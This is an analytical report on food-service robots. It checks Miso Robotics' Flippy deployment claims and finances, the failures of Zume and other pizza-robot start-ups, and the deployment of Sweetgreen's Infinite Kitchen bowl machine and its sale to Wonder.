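An announcement can be accurate and still mislead. In the November 2025 press release, Rich Hull, Bell's successor, called the new machine "the Flippy that brands are deploying at scale with confidence". Miso removed the Jack in the Box robot that month. The following March, Fast Casual's *Miso Robotics' Flippy Fry Station robot surpasses 5M baskets* (2026) reported that Miso "has already deployed" Flippy at White Castle, Jack in the Box and Wing Zone. Those deployments did happen, but readers could easily take the sentence as a list of current customers.

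Customer logos are also weak evidence of robots in service. The page where Miso Robotics sells its shares has a heading about being "live in kitchens" for partners like White Castle and Jersey Mike's, above the logos of those chains and of Auntie Anne's, Häagen-Dazs and Cinnabon. QSRweb (2026) lists Jersey Mike's operators, Auntie Anne's, Cinnabon and Häagen-Dazs as users of Zignyl, a restaurant-management program. Miso bought the business of Zignyl's maker in January 2026. Restaurants can use the program for staff scheduling without owning a fryer.

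The counts of machines in service allow a rough check on the figure of five million baskets. Interpolating between them gives about 55 machine-years by March 2026. Each machine would then have averaged about 90,000 baskets a year, or 250 a day, which is believable for a busy restaurant. The milestone is probably genuine, but a dozen or so machines would reach it in about five years, so it is not evidence of growth.

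According to an advertisement on Barchart, the baskets took over 200,000 hours of operation, so the average was about 25 an hour. Miso says the newest Flippy can do 120 baskets an hour. Most of the hours came from older machines that were about half as fast, so they ran at roughly two-fifths of their capacity. This estimate of utilisation is crude, but a low figure is plausible because demand at a fry station comes in peaks and the robot has nothing to fry when there are no orders.

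Partnerships with suppliers are also weak evidence of orders. In March 2023 Ecolab, a cleaning and hygiene company with about 6,000 salespeople, invested $15 million in Miso, and it later set up a dedicated sales effort for Flippy. Fewer Flippy robots were in service at the end of 2025 than in autumn 2023, so a shortage of salespeople was probably not the main obstacle.

### Revenue and losses

The company's accounts are a second check on the count, because a machine in service should bring in a monthly fee. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Miso Robotics' annual report, *Form C-AR* (2025), and those for 2025 from its *Form C-AR* (2026). The last column is each year's revenue divided by the machine count nearest the end of that year.

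| Year | Revenue | Cost of revenue | Net loss | Machines | Revenue per machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $273,000 | More than revenue | $45.4 million | 10 | $27,000 |
| 2023 | $493,000 | $1.25 million | $24.5 million | 17 | $29,000 |
| 2024 | $385,000 | $1.63 million | $20.9 million | 13 | $30,000 |
| 2025 | $515,000 | $1.43 million | $19.5 million | 14 | $37,000 |

Hull told Rogelberg that a Flippy costs a restaurant about $5,000 a month, or $60,000 a year. Fourteen machines at that price would bring in $840,000 a year. Miso's total revenue in 2025 was about three-fifths of that, so it has been collecting less per machine than the quoted price. Older contracts may have lower fees, and some machines will have worked for only part of the year.

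Miso's revenue grew by 34% in 2025, but it fell from $311,000 in the first half to about $204,000 in the second, when the company was promoting its new generation of robots. The first-half figure was unaudited, so some of the drop may be an accounting correction. The fall in annual revenue in 2024 was milder than it looks, because usage fees rose slightly, from $367,000 to $375,000. Installation fees dropped from $126,000 to $10,000 because Miso was installing very little.

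Cost of revenue covers parts, depreciation of the robots, servicing, and a share of staff and premises. In 2023 Miso spent about $2.50 on these for every dollar of revenue. In 2024 it spent about $2.90, excluding a $528,000 write-down of obsolete stock. In 2025 it spent about $2.80, so two years of new engineering had not lowered the cost per dollar of revenue.

Cheaper hardware would bring limited savings. Hull says the arm cost $80,000 five years ago and costs 80% less today, or about $16,000. Miso's cost of revenue in 2025 was about $100,000 per machine in service. Much of that must be staff and overheads, which fall per machine only if the fleet grows.

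Miso's net loss has more than halved since 2022, mainly because the company cut its spending. Research costs fell from $20.2 million to $8.0 million in two years, and the full-time staff shrank from about 55 in January 2025 to 41 a year later. But sales and marketing spending rose from $0.6 million in 2023 to $4.1 million in 2024, more than ten times that year's revenue, and Miso attributed the increase to promoting its share offerings. Many of its announcements are therefore aimed mainly at investors, which makes them weaker evidence about restaurants.

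Miso's auditor attached a "going concern" note to the company's accounts, meaning there was substantial doubt whether Miso could keep operating for another year without new money. Miso has found the money so far. The share-sale page listed the company's value as $393 million, or about $28 million for each Flippy in service at the end of 2025.

### The third-generation argument

Miso argues that the early counts were never a fair test. In Republic's *Third Generation's the Charm*, an interview for crowdfunding investors, Hull said that the first two generations of a disruptive product are "always a little bit messy" and that the third is usually the one that scales. The new Flippy is half the size of the old one and twice as fast. It installs overnight instead of over a couple of days, and requires no money down. Miso has also built up round-the-clock support and a national network of technicians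 because, in Hull's view, young companies often put machines in restaurants before they can maintain them.

The last point is persuasive because Miso cited support costs as its reason for removing old machines in 2023. The smaller footprint also addresses Bell's complaint about kitchen layouts. These improvements to known faults make the new machine more likely to succeed than Flippy 2 was.

The general rule about third generations is much weaker. People remember the third generation of products that succeeded. Products that failed at the third generation are easy to forget, and those that failed earlier never reached it. The numbering is also flexible. Miso has built a burger arm, a stadium fryer, a rail-mounted fryer, Flippy 2 and the present machine, which could therefore count as the fifth generation. In the same interview, Hull explained why Miso had bought the patents of Zume, a failed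 pizza company, with a different rule, that the second wave of companies succeeds, as Facebook did after MySpace.

The record so far is short. Third-generation machines were in kitchens by January 2025, and over the rest of that year the installed base rose from 13 to 14. This net gain understates new installations because the Jack in the Box robot was removed, and Miso may also have replaced old machines with new ones at White Castle. Two operators, DHUDC LLC and Nio's LLC, had signed contracts by November 2025 but had no machines at the end of December.

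In 2026 Miso announced new sites at a first Carl's Jr. restaurant, a basketball arena and the Cal Poly Pomona campus. If each has one machine and nothing else has changed, the total is 17, the same as in October 2023. Hull sees the arena and the campus as openings into much larger markets. They may be, but Miso's earlier opening into Jack in the Box did not lead to wide use there.

Four things in the next filings would support the company's case:

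- The count passes 17 by a clear margin. Thirty machines at the end of 2026 would be more than double the year before and well outside anything Miso has managed.

- An existing customer orders more. White Castle going from 13 to 30 would mean more than a dozen new brands with one machine each, because White Castle knows what the robot is like to live with.

- Usage fees grow faster than the cost of revenue. If Miso doubles its fleet and still spends nearly $3 for each dollar it earns, it will need investors to pay for every new restaurant.

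- The contract list gains few end dates. By the end of 2025, three of the seven contracts on it had finished, all of them CaliBurger's.

Crowdfunding rules require Miso to publish its annual report within 120 days of the year's end, so its 2026 accounts should appear by the end of April 2027. Even if the installed base doubled every year from 14 at the end of 2025, it would reach 896 at the end of 2031 and would not pass the 1,000-restaurant threshold until 2032.

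## Checking the whole job: pizza robots

A count of machines in service doesn't show how much of the work each machine does. The next step is to list every part of the job, from raw ingredient to customer, and mark who or what does each one. The list should be based on the job itself rather than the maker's description, which naturally focuses on the steps the machine performs.

Pizza is a good case for checking the whole job because every pizza goes through much the same steps, and since 2015 start-ups have automated nearly all of them, though rarely all at once. The best-funded start-up, Zume, raised about $445 million and sold pizzas for less than four years.

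### Zume's kitchen

Alex Garden, who had run video-game studios, and Julia Collins, a restaurateur, founded Zume Pizza in Mountain View, California, in 2015. Zume began selling pizza in 2016, by delivery only. The list below follows a pizza through the business around 2017. It draws on PMQ's *The Robots Are Coming*, KQED's *Robots Making Pizza Still Need a Human Touch*, MPR News' *Our robot overlords are now delivering pizza* (2016), and Lien's account of the kitchen in *Serving pizzas made by robots* (2017).

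| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Prepare ingredients and make the sauce | People |
| Put dough in the press, then move the base to the conveyor | People |
| Press the dough flat | A press, from July 2017 (cooks by hand before that) |
| Dispense the sauce | Two dispensers, Pepe and Giorgio |
| Spread the sauce | Marta, a fast picking robot |
| Add cheese and toppings | People |
| Put the pizza in the first oven | Bruno, a robot arm |
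| Move the part-baked pizza to a rack | Another robot |
| Load the racks onto a truck | People |
| Put the pizza in one of the truck's ovens | The driver or a second employee |
| Time the final bake | Software |
| Slice the pizza and take it to the door | The driver |

Machines did half of these twelve steps. Collins told KQED that Zume had considered automating the toppings too, but picking them up takes dexterity and a soft touch. People also did most of the work between machines, such as carrying dough to the conveyor and racks to the truck.

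Some of the trouble occurred where one part of the production line met the next. Soon after opening, Zume found holes in some of its pizzas, caused by a small gap between two conveyor belts. If the belts stopped for as little as two seconds, the dough sagged into the gap and tore when they restarted. Josh Goldberg, the chief technology officer, reprogrammed the belts so that they never stopped with a pizza over the gap. Whenever the chefs changed the dough or sauce, the engineers had to adjust the robots to the new texture. Zume employed 20 software engineers and 20 kitchen staff, according to Lien.

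Zume estimated that its kitchen could make ten times as many pizzas as a pizzeria with a comparable staff. Hein reported in *Pizza automation* that Zume sold more than 400 pizzas a day and had more than 130 full-time and part-time employees, or about three pizzas per employee per day. Lien put an ordinary pizzeria's sales at about 200 a day, so Zume sold about as many pizzas as two pizzerias. Garden planned to cut the kitchen crew from six to two, but the company needed 20 engineers to run the line.

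By August 2018, Zume said the kitchen could make about 370 pizzas an hour, according to Business Insider's *How a video game wunderkind promised a robot revolution that mesmerized SoftBank*. At that rate, 400 pizzas would take little more than an hour, so the business evidently did not need faster cooking.

In the same article, a former employee made the more serious charge that the robots shed metal shavings and could not pass food safety inspections. Photographs confirmed shavings in the food preparation area, but the claim about inspections comes only from that employee.

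### Baking in moving trucks

Garden told Hein that baking pizza on the way to the customer was his original idea and that the robots came later. Zume's software predicted what people in an area would order, and a truck set out with part-baked pizzas already on board. Most trucks had 28 ovens and some had 56. The software turned on the oven holding a customer's pizza four minutes before the truck arrived. One kitchen could serve a whole metropolitan area without shops, and Collins told PMQ that rent was only about 1.5% of Zume's revenue, compared with as much as 10% at many Californian restaurants.

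When Zume baked pizzas in moving trucks, the cheese ran everywhere if a truck turned or hit a bump, two people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg Businessweek for *Inside the Firings at SoftBank's Robot Pizza Startup*. So Zume stopped baking on the move and parked the trucks in central spots, and cars and mopeds carried the finished pizzas to customers.

Zume had already planned to park its trucks during busy periods. Collins explained in 2017 that a truck baked while driving from door to door only when it had about four orders or fewer. With more orders, it parked and smaller vehicles made the deliveries. Baking on the move, the feature that made Zume famous, was therefore for quiet hours, when a truck with 28 ovens was an expensive way to deliver four orders. James McKenzie argues in *Robot-cooked pizza delivered to your door?* that mopeds, bicycles and cars deliver single pizzas far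 more cheaply than trucks of that size.

The trucks were also unreliable. Former employees told Business Insider that crews often cooked at the Mountain View base and delivered in their own cars. At one catering job the ovens in two trucks failed, and the staff made pizzas for more than 100 people in a toaster oven.

None of this would have shown in the demonstration that mattered most, which took place in a parked truck. In 2018 Garden took the truck to the Californian estate of Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, who climbed aboard in the driveway to watch its ovens bake robot-made pizzas.

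### SoftBank's money and the end of Zume

SoftBank invested $375 million in Zume in November 2018, with up to twice that amount to follow if the business gained traction. QSR Web's *Flippy maker Miso Robotics buys Zume IP to launch pizza automation* (2026) gives the reported valuation as $2.25 billion. Business Insider's sources put it between $1 billion and $2.25 billion, and *What the struggles of pizza and coffee-making robots mean for investors* (Vanian, 2020) cites $1 billion from PitchBook, a company that tracks deals. The $2.25 billion figure is best treated as an upper estimate.

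By then Zume had begun to present itself as a supplier of automation to other food businesses. In mid-2018 it forecast revenue of about $250 million for the last quarter of 2020, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. A person familiar with its finances said revenue for all of 2019 was well under $1 million. FedEx, UPS and the supermarket chain Kroger turned down Garden's requests for investment and for help with the 10,000 vans he thought he would need.

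In 2019 Zume bought Pivot Packaging, a maker of compostable containers, and in January 2020 it closed its pizza business to focus on packaging. Its boxes had had one public trial, which lasted a day at a Pizza Hut in Phoenix. The boxes contained PFAS, a group of chemicals that can harm people, and some places, including San Francisco, did not allow them to be used for food. Zume laid off more workers in April 2020. It shut down in 2023 and hired a restructuring firm to sell its assets, according to Bloomberg's *Fallen Pizza Startup Zume Shuts Down After Raising Millions* (2023).

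Reports of how many people lost their jobs range from "over 200" to "more than 500". Most are compatible because they cover different dates and places. Mountain View Voice's *Zume Pizza lays off 172 workers in Mountain View* (2020) found state filings for 172 layoffs in Mountain View and 80 in San Francisco, a total of 252. GeekWire's *Pizza-making robot startup Zume will shut Seattle office* adds 78 from a Washington state filing, which accounts for 330 of the 360 layoffs the company announced for January. The other 30 people may have worked at its other sites. Business Insider's *Leaked memo* reports roughly 200 more layoffs in April, which left about 100 employees. The two rounds total about 560, which is probably what McKenzie means by "more than 500".

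The percentages differ because reporters used different staff totals. Zume said it laid off 53% of its workforce in January, which implies about 680 employees before the layoffs. That fits Bloomberg Businessweek's count of a little over 300 who remained. Fast Casual's *Pizza robot startup, Zume, reportedly laying off most of its workforce* (2020) had reported anonymous sources' prediction of up to 400 layoffs, or 80% of staff. The prediction was wrong for January, but the two rounds of layoffs together removed about 80% of the staff.

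The totals for money raised vary less. Fortune (2023) gives $445 million, Business Insider gives $446 million, and Bloomberg rounds to $450 million. The "$500 million" in some headlines is the same sum rounded up further. Restaurant Hospitality cites $423 million from Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, and notes that the exact number is in dispute. About $445 million is the best single figure. *Why food robot startups fail?* (DigitalFoodLab, 2022) puts spending at $10 million a day, which is too high to use, since at that rate Zume would have spent everything it ever raised in about six weeks.

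For forecasting purposes, Zume's pizza robots ended in January 2020, and the company that closed in 2023 was a packaging company. In the article Restaurant Hospitality carried, Clayton Wood, a former chief executive of the rival company Picnic, complained to Nation's Restaurant News that people treated Zume's failure as proof that pizza robots could not work, even though Zume had not made any for years. He was right about the date, but ending in 2020 instead of 2023 doesn't make the result any better.

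### Five other pizza machines

Picnic, a Seattle company founded in 2016, automated part of the job with its Pizza Station, which applied sauce, cheese and toppings, including the step that Zume had left to people. A worker still chose the size and the amounts. According to ASME's *How Automation Is Changing Food*, people carried the pizzas to the oven and sliced them when Picnic showed the machine at the CES technology fair in 2020. One worker with the machine could make up to 100 pizzas an hour, according to GeekWire's *Robot pizza startup runs out of dough*, or up to 130, according to KIRO 7 (2026).

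Picnic raised about $50 million, tested its machine with Domino's in 2022, and placed others in stadiums, universities and large stores. In May 2024 it announced a partnership for a "national rollout" (Allinson, 2024, *Picnic Works and Roboworx team up for national rollout*). The company had about 20 employees that year, down from about 100 in 2023. It became insolvent and handed its assets to a liquidator on 11 May 2026.

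Wood, who had left in 2023, blamed the shift from easy money in 2018 and 2019 to the collapse of funding in 2022. According to The Spoon's *As Picnic Shuts Down and Sells Assets*, Picnic was never profitable. Coverage of its closure gives no total for machines in service, so its rollout cannot be checked as Flippy's can. Lee Kindell, the owner of Moto Pizza in Seattle and one of Picnic's keenest customers, was left with $250,000 of idle machines, which he called a "robot aquarium".

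**Pazzi**, in Paris, automated almost all the work of making a pizza. Its robots flattened the dough, added sauce and toppings, and baked, sliced and boxed the pizza behind a glass wall, and could make 80 pizzas an hour, according to The Spoon's *Pazzi Opens Robotic Pizza Restaurant in Paris*. The company only ever had two restaurants, a pilot that opened in a suburb in 2019 and one that opened in central Paris in 2021.

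A French court liquidated Pazzi in 2022. The company had raised over €12 million and had 35 employees left. The Spoon's *French Robot Pizza Restaurant Startup Pazzi Shuts Its Doors* quotes a post in which Philippe Goldman, Pazzi's chief executive, blamed weak French funding for hardware and public mistrust of robots. The Fox News columnist Kurt Knutsson reports that Goldman also gave less flattering reasons. Goldman said it was hard to run a technology company and a restaurant at once, because the two have different customers and business models, and that he had been slow to build a strong executive team.

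Piestro designed a vending machine that would hold dough, add sauce, cheese and toppings, and bake a pizza in about three minutes. Its record shows that orders can be weak evidence that machines will be deployed. In August 2021 the pizza chain 800 Degrees announced plans for 3,600 machines over five years. By that October Piestro claimed orders for more than 5,000, and by July 2022 it valued them at $580 million. But at the start of October 2021 it had only just raised the money to develop the first version that would serve paying customers.

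The Spoon's *Massimo de Marco on Why Piestro Decided to Build a Back-of-House Pizza* (2022) then reports that Piestro would also build a smaller machine for restaurant kitchens that added only sauce, cheese and pepperoni. Large chains had told De Marco, the chief executive, that they wanted this because they already owned $55,000 ovens and were not going to remove them. QSR Web lists Piestro among the pizza robot companies that have since failed, but gives no reason.

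**Basil Street** also sold pizza from vending machines, but its machines only had to bake pizzas that arrived flash-frozen, which took about three minutes. By July 2021 the company had finished a five-machine pilot and planned to have about 50 machines by that autumn and up to 100 by the end of the year, according to Vending Times' *Basil Street completes pilot launch for automated pizza vending machines* (2021).

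Basil Street had a dozen machines in service when it put its assets up for sale in April 2022. The Spoon's *Basil Street Pizza Taking Final Bids for Assets to Pizza Robot Business* counts about 30, but that includes machines the company had built and not deployed. Some months earlier, the company had been talking about putting machines in 200 airports. PMQ's *Basil Street Pizza Closes* cites the trade newsletter Ottomate, which attributed the closure to manufacturing delays in China during the pandemic and to crowdfunding rules that made the company lose a year of investment.

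Stellar Pizza, founded by former SpaceX engineers, returned to the idea of pizza from a truck. Its machine was meant to make the dough, roll it out, top it and bake it. According to Tangermann's *Robot Pizza Startup Shuts Down After Cheese Kept Sliding Off*, chief executive Benson Tsai was aiming at Domino's and wasn't trying to match a Neapolitan pizzeria. Stellar was still developing the robot in 2023. The lists of failed pizza robot companies that The Spoon and QSR Web published in 2026 do not include it. That is poor evidence that it succeeded, so a forecaster should find out what happened to Stellar before counting it as a success or a failure.

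| Company | What the machine did | Most sites or machines in service | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zume | Dough pressing, sauce, first bake | One kitchen and 11 trucks in 2017 | Left pizza in January 2020 |
| Picnic | Sauce, cheese and toppings | No published total | Insolvent in May 2026 |
| Pazzi | Dough to box | 2 restaurants | Liquidated in 2022 |
| Piestro | Dough to baked pizza | None by October 2021 | Closed by June 2026 |
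| Basil Street | Baking frozen pizzas | About 12 machines | Sold off in 2022 |
| Stellar Pizza | Dough to baked pizza, in a truck | Not established | Not established |

### Topping only or the whole pizza

In 2022 several observers thought that simpler machines were doing better. DigitalFoodLab, a consultancy, argued that start-ups had wasted money on costly robot arms that copied human movements, and praised Picnic for using simpler technology that needed a few more people. The Spoon's *Pizzametry, Pioneering Maker of Pizza-Making Robotic Kiosks, Is Looking for a Buyer* also described companies like Picnic as gaining ground while the makers of pizza kiosks struggled. Piestro's turn towards kitchens was consistent with this view.

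Picnic got further than the others in one important way, by putting machines into the kitchens of businesses that had no part in building them, while Zume and Pazzi had to find their own diners. It also lasted ten years. But it raised about four times as much money as Pazzi, which would have kept it going longer with any design. Picnic's is also the only topping machine here with a substantial record, and the company became insolvent, so its case is weak evidence for the simpler design.

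Judging by the job list, a machine that only added toppings was probably hard to sell because someone still had to stand beside it, set it up, carry each pizza to the oven and slice it. At an ordinary pizzeria making 200 pizzas a day, Lien's figure, a machine that makes 100 an hour has about two hours of work. Picnic seems to have reached a similar view, because in 2024 it turned from pizzerias to stadiums and cafeterias, which need large numbers of similar pizzas.

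Pazzi had the opposite problem. Machines did almost every job on its list, but the company still failed, with only two restaurants to pay for developing the technology. It had to be good at both building robots and running restaurants, and it had nothing to sell to a customer who wanted only part of the system. Checking the whole job is therefore better for finding a weak machine than for confirming a strong business. If the machines leave a job undone, the restaurant still has to pay someone to do it, but even a restaurant where machines do every job may not sell enough pizza.

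### Was Zume too early?

Miso Robotics bought Zume's technology and more than 300 patents in June 2026 for an undisclosed price. Rich Hull, Miso's chief executive, told QSR Web that Zume's technology was "fantastic" but that the market for food automation "just wasn't there". PMQ's *A $2 Billion Pizza Robot Dream Lives Again* quotes him as saying that Zume "may have been a bit too early for the market". He thinks restaurants need robots more now because workers are harder to find and afford. Unlike Zume, Miso will not try to cook in vans.

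Companies that offered pizza robots during a labour shortage also struggled, which suggests that bad timing was not Zume's only problem. Basil Street and Pazzi both closed in 2022, and Picnic laid off staff early the next year. American restaurants have found it easier to keep workers since then, so a company that launches there now will find them less desperate for robots.

Robotics 24/7's *7 Pizza Making Robot Startups Trying to Get a Slice* is a fairer sample than a list of famous failures, because its editors chose the companies in 2022 without knowing what would happen to them. Of the seven it listed as still in business, at least three (Pazzi, Picnic and Piestro) had closed by mid-2026.

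Hull could reply that the later companies ran out of money, as Wood says of Picnic. Andra Keay, who runs the industry group Silicon Valley Robotics, told Vanian in 2020 that venture investors want large returns within a few years, but robots take far longer to develop. Both points are reasonable and probably explain when some of these companies closed. But they don't help the case for Zume, which had more money than all the others and sold only as much pizza as two pizzerias. Anyone who accepts both explanations has to believe that pizza robots need a labour shortage and cheap capital in the same years, which should lower their forecast.

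Zume's known faults also had little to do with timing. Cheese slides in a turning truck whether wages are high or low, and a truck costs more to run than a moped. McKenzie concludes that the company misunderstood the economics of pizza delivery, where margins are small and customers would not pay extra for a slightly fresher pizza. This explanation fits the sales figures better than bad timing does.

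"Too early" is partly true of the machines. In 2017 Collins thought that toppings needed human hands, and by 2019 Picnic was demonstrating a machine that applied them. But Hull claimed nearly the reverse, that the technology was ready and the customers were not.

Hull's description of what he bought also needs checking against the job list. He told QSR Web that Zume's robots can do everything from stretching the dough to adding toppings and boxing the pizza. When Business Insider toured the kitchen in August 2018, the robots pressed dough, dispensed and spread sauce, and moved pizzas in and out of the oven. Zume may have automated the other steps later, or its patents may describe machines it never used. Miso is now looking for restaurant brands to help develop a pizza robot, so it has yet to start a pilot. The first thing to ask for is a list of steps showing which ones a machine has done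 in a working restaurant.

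## Finding out why a pilot ended or shrank: salad, bowl and coffee machines

A forecaster needs to know why a pilot ended or stayed small before treating it as evidence against the next machine. If the machine kept breaking down, a better one may succeed. If it worked but cost more than it saved, a lower price or higher wages could change the result. If the owner ran out of money or changed priorities, the ending is only weak evidence about the machine. If diners stayed away, better engineering probably won't bring them back.

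| Cause | Signs | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The machine did not work | Staff go back to doing the job by hand while the restaurant stays open | Contract end dates, former employees |
| It worked but did not pay | The customer keeps its machines but orders few more | Counts at successive dates, the customer's accounts |
| The owner ran out of money or changed priorities | Cuts across the company, including things unrelated to the robot | Cash balances, insolvency papers |
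| Customers stayed away | Lower sales at sites with the machine than at similar sites without it | Sales by site, which companies seldom publish |

The causes overlap, because a machine that jams twice a day is also expensive to run, and most failed companies have run out of money by the time they close, whatever went wrong first. A useful test is whether an owner with plenty of money would have carried on. Zume gave up pizza little more than a year after SoftBank invested $375 million, so a shortage of money is a poor explanation for that decision.

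The Infinite Kitchen, the bowl-filling line, is a good case to practise on. Sweetgreen, a publicly traded salad chain, installed the lines, reported how many it had, and then sold the business that makes them.

### From Spyce's restaurants to Sweetgreen's

Michael Farid, Kale Rogers, Brady Knight and Luke Schlueter started Spyce in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2015. In their first restaurant, in Boston, automated woks tossed and heated the food for each bowl and a person added the garnish. A later design moved bowls along a line of ingredient dispensers.

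Sweetgreen bought Spyce in 2021 for about $70 million, according to Restaurant Dive. In the *Earnings call transcript* (2025) for Sweetgreen's third quarter, chief executive Jonathan Neman said that no restaurant automation platform was for sale at the time and that Spyce's technology was "really a prototype in a couple of stores". A couple of restaurants is too few to tell whether Spyce could have made money by selling bowls. Its restaurants never grew into a chain, so Spyce belongs with the companies that changed their business.

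Sweetgreen opened its first restaurant with an Infinite Kitchen in May 2023 in Naperville, a suburb of Chicago. QSR Magazine (2023) reported that workers there still prepared the ingredients from scratch, then loaded them into the machine, which assembled every order. A conveyor carries each bowl past the dispensers, and a turntable spins it while the ingredients drop in. Nation's Restaurant News reported that people at the end of the line added herbs and avocado, and that a host, a new job at the chain, helped customers. The machine therefore does nearly all of the assembly and almost none of the washing, chopping and cooking.

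QSR Magazine gives the machine's speed as 400 to 500 bowls, plates and sides an hour, about 50 percent more than a typical Sweetgreen's two assembly lines combined. Marc Lore, who runs Spyce's current owner, Wonder, prefers to compare the machine with one worker, whose output he put at 30 to 45 bowls an hour (Gerut, 2026, *Marc Lore’s robots make 500 burrito bowls an hour*). That makes the machine at least eleven times as fast. Both comparisons can be true if a busy restaurant has six to eleven people on its lines. But a restaurant replaces a whole line, so the 50 percent figure is the useful one, and the extra speed only matters when there is a queue.

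### What Sweetgreen says it gained

The early results from Naperville were good. Sweetgreen hired a third fewer people there than at a comparable new restaurant. The site had $2.8 million in sales in its first year, and staff turnover was roughly 45% lower than at a standard restaurant, according to Restaurant Dive. Naperville's restaurant-level margin, the share of sales left after the restaurant's own running costs, reached 31.1% in the second quarter of 2024. At the first two sites with the machine, the average order was over 10% larger than in the surrounding markets.

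Good results at two restaurants might just reflect their locations. Sweetgreen's later figures cover more sites and compare them with restaurants of similar age and sales. On the 2025 call, Neman said the machine saved about 7% of sales in labour and nearly 1% in food costs. On annual sales of $2.8 million, that is about $220,000.

The figures have weaknesses. Sweetgreen chooses the comparison restaurants and publishes only the difference. It also decides where to put machines largely by their expected economic benefit, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to regulators, so the restaurants without a machine would probably gain less from having one. Restaurant-level margin excludes depreciation (Sweetgreen, 2025), so the savings do not account for the cost of buying the machine. According to Restaurant Dive, each machine cost $450,000 to $500,000 in early 2024, and more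 when installed in an existing restaurant.

The claims about accuracy and reliability are harder to use. Neman promised "perfect accuracy" and Lore says the bowls have "no errors", but neither gives an error rate. Neman also said in 2023 that uptime had been perfect, but the first machine had been working for less than a month.

Wonder reports 99.99% uptime for its own first machine, according to Fast Casual's *Wonder debuts automated bowl-assembly system, plans Northeast and Texas expansion* (2026). In a kitchen open 15 hours a day, that allows about five seconds of stoppage a day, so a two-minute jam would use up three weeks' allowance. Wonder may be counting only failures that shut down the whole line. The number of interventions per day would be more useful to a restaurant.

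### Why Sweetgreen sold the maker

In November 2025 Sweetgreen agreed to sell Spyce for $186.4 million to Wonder, which cooks food from dozens of restaurant brands in shared kitchens. Wonder paid $100 million in cash and the rest in its own shares. About 38 Spyce employees moved with the business, including the four founders. The sale closed on 29 December.

The record suggests that Sweetgreen had not given up on the robot, and each possible cause can be checked in turn.

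The machine probably did not fail. MarketBeat reported that Sweetgreen opened eight restaurants with the machine in the last quarter of 2025, the same quarter in which it announced the sale. Sweetgreen also signed a long-term agreement to buy more machines. A chain whose machines kept stopping would have looked for a way to get rid of them. In its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), Sweetgreen warns investors that a serious malfunction could force it to close the affected restaurants, but it describes no such closure.

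**Did customers stay away?** Customers did stay away, but mostly from restaurants without a machine. Sales at established restaurants fell 9.5% year on year in the third quarter of 2025, when fewer than a tenth of the chain's restaurants had the Infinite Kitchen. Sweetgreen blamed weaker consumer spending and a change to its loyalty programme. In August, Neman said that only a third of locations consistently met the company's standard, and that the rest fell short on sourcing, cooking and uniformity (Fortune, 2025). An assembly machine can help with uniformity, but not with sourcing or cooking.

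The evidence that diners like the machine is weaker. NACS's *Sweetgreen to Expand its Tech-Centric, Automated Kitchens* cites a Sweetgreen survey in which 90% of guests reported a positive experience at the automated restaurants, but a survey of guests misses anyone who disliked the idea enough to eat elsewhere.

The best-supported explanation for the sale is that Sweetgreen needed the money. Its cash fell from $214.8 million at the end of 2024 to $89.2 million at the end of 2025, and the $100 million from Wonder arrived the next day. By late June 2026 Sweetgreen had $142.6 million, so without the sale it would have had roughly $43 million. The company also expected to save about $8 million a year in overheads by no longer employing the Spyce team.

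An analyst on the 2025 call asked why Sweetgreen was selling now, apart from its cash position. Neman answered that the technology was mature enough that Sweetgreen didn't need to own it, and that Wonder could make machines on a larger scale. This is a sensible reason for a salad chain to stop building robots, but it would have been just as sensible a year earlier, when Sweetgreen's sales were growing, so it explains the decision to sell better than the timing.

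Sweetgreen's own decisions are the most useful evidence on whether the machine pays for itself, and they seem to show that it does in some restaurants and not in others, as is common with kitchen equipment. A new restaurant is the cheapest place to install the machine, because the builders can plan the kitchen around it. Yet Sweetgreen has put one in only about half of its new restaurants. If every site could save 8% of sales, it would be odd to leave the machine out of the other half. Sweetgreen presumably expects some sites to be too small, too quiet or otherwise unsuitable.

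### How many there are now

Sweetgreen's latest published count, as of 28 June 2026, is 35 machines in 287 restaurants. The earlier figures in the table come from the company's annual report, trade coverage and MarketBeat's *Sweetgreen Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024).

| Date | Restaurants with an Infinite Kitchen |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 1 |
| Early 2024 | 2 |
| November 2024 | 10 |
| 28 December 2025 | 30 of 281 |
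| Early 2026 | 32 |
| 28 June 2026 | 35 of 287 |

When Wonder announced the debut in September 2026, it had one machine of its own, in a Midtown Manhattan kitchen. That machine handles 68 ingredients for six restaurant brands, and staff still finish each order. Wonder planned to add tens of locations in 2027. The latest published figures therefore total about 36 machines.

News reports were often out of date. When the sale closed, Restaurant Business' *Sweetgreen completes sale of Spyce robotics business to Wonder* reported the machine in "more than 20" of 270 locations, although Sweetgreen had it in 30. Lore gave the number as 32 in June 2026, a few weeks before the quarterly count of 35. Both press figures were too low, whereas those for Flippy were too high.

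The count will probably grow slowly, because Sweetgreen mostly installs the machine in new restaurants and is opening fewer of them. It opened 35 in 2025. In November 2025 it forecast 15 to 20 openings for 2026, then cut that to about 15 in February, about 13 in August and about 10 in November. Fast Casual's *Sweetgreen sales slip again in Q3, October comps turn positive* (2026) reports that the company expects about half as many in 2027, or around five. If half of those have a machine and Sweetgreen converts few older restaurants, the count will be about 40 at the end of 2027.

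Installing machines in the 252 older restaurants that lack them would cost $113 million to $126 million, at $450,000 to $500,000 each, before the extra cost of fitting them into existing kitchens. That is most of the cash Sweetgreen had in June.

### Failure, success or partial deployment

The Infinite Kitchen has fallen far short of Sweetgreen's own forecast. In June 2023 Neman predicted that every location would be automated within five years, but three years later about one in eight was. To meet his date, Sweetgreen would have to convert around 250 restaurants by mid-2028, but it plans to open about five in 2027.

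One argument that the Infinite Kitchen succeeded is that Sweetgreen has two and a half times as many of them as Miso had Flippys in all its customers' kitchens at the end of 2025. The number of Infinite Kitchens has risen at every date on record. Spyce also sold for more than two and a half times what Sweetgreen had paid for it. But almost half the price came in shares of a private company, valued at its latest funding round, so it is weaker evidence of success than it seems. Sweetgreen's $160.6 million accounting gain also compares the price with Spyce's small book value, without subtracting what Sweetgreen had spent developing the machine over four years.

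"Partial deployment" is a better label for Sweetgreen's machine than "quiet scale-back". The machine is in lasting use, but it does only one step of the job and is in far fewer restaurants than its owner announced. The scale-back label doesn't fit because Sweetgreen has kept adding machines and has publicly explained its slower openings.

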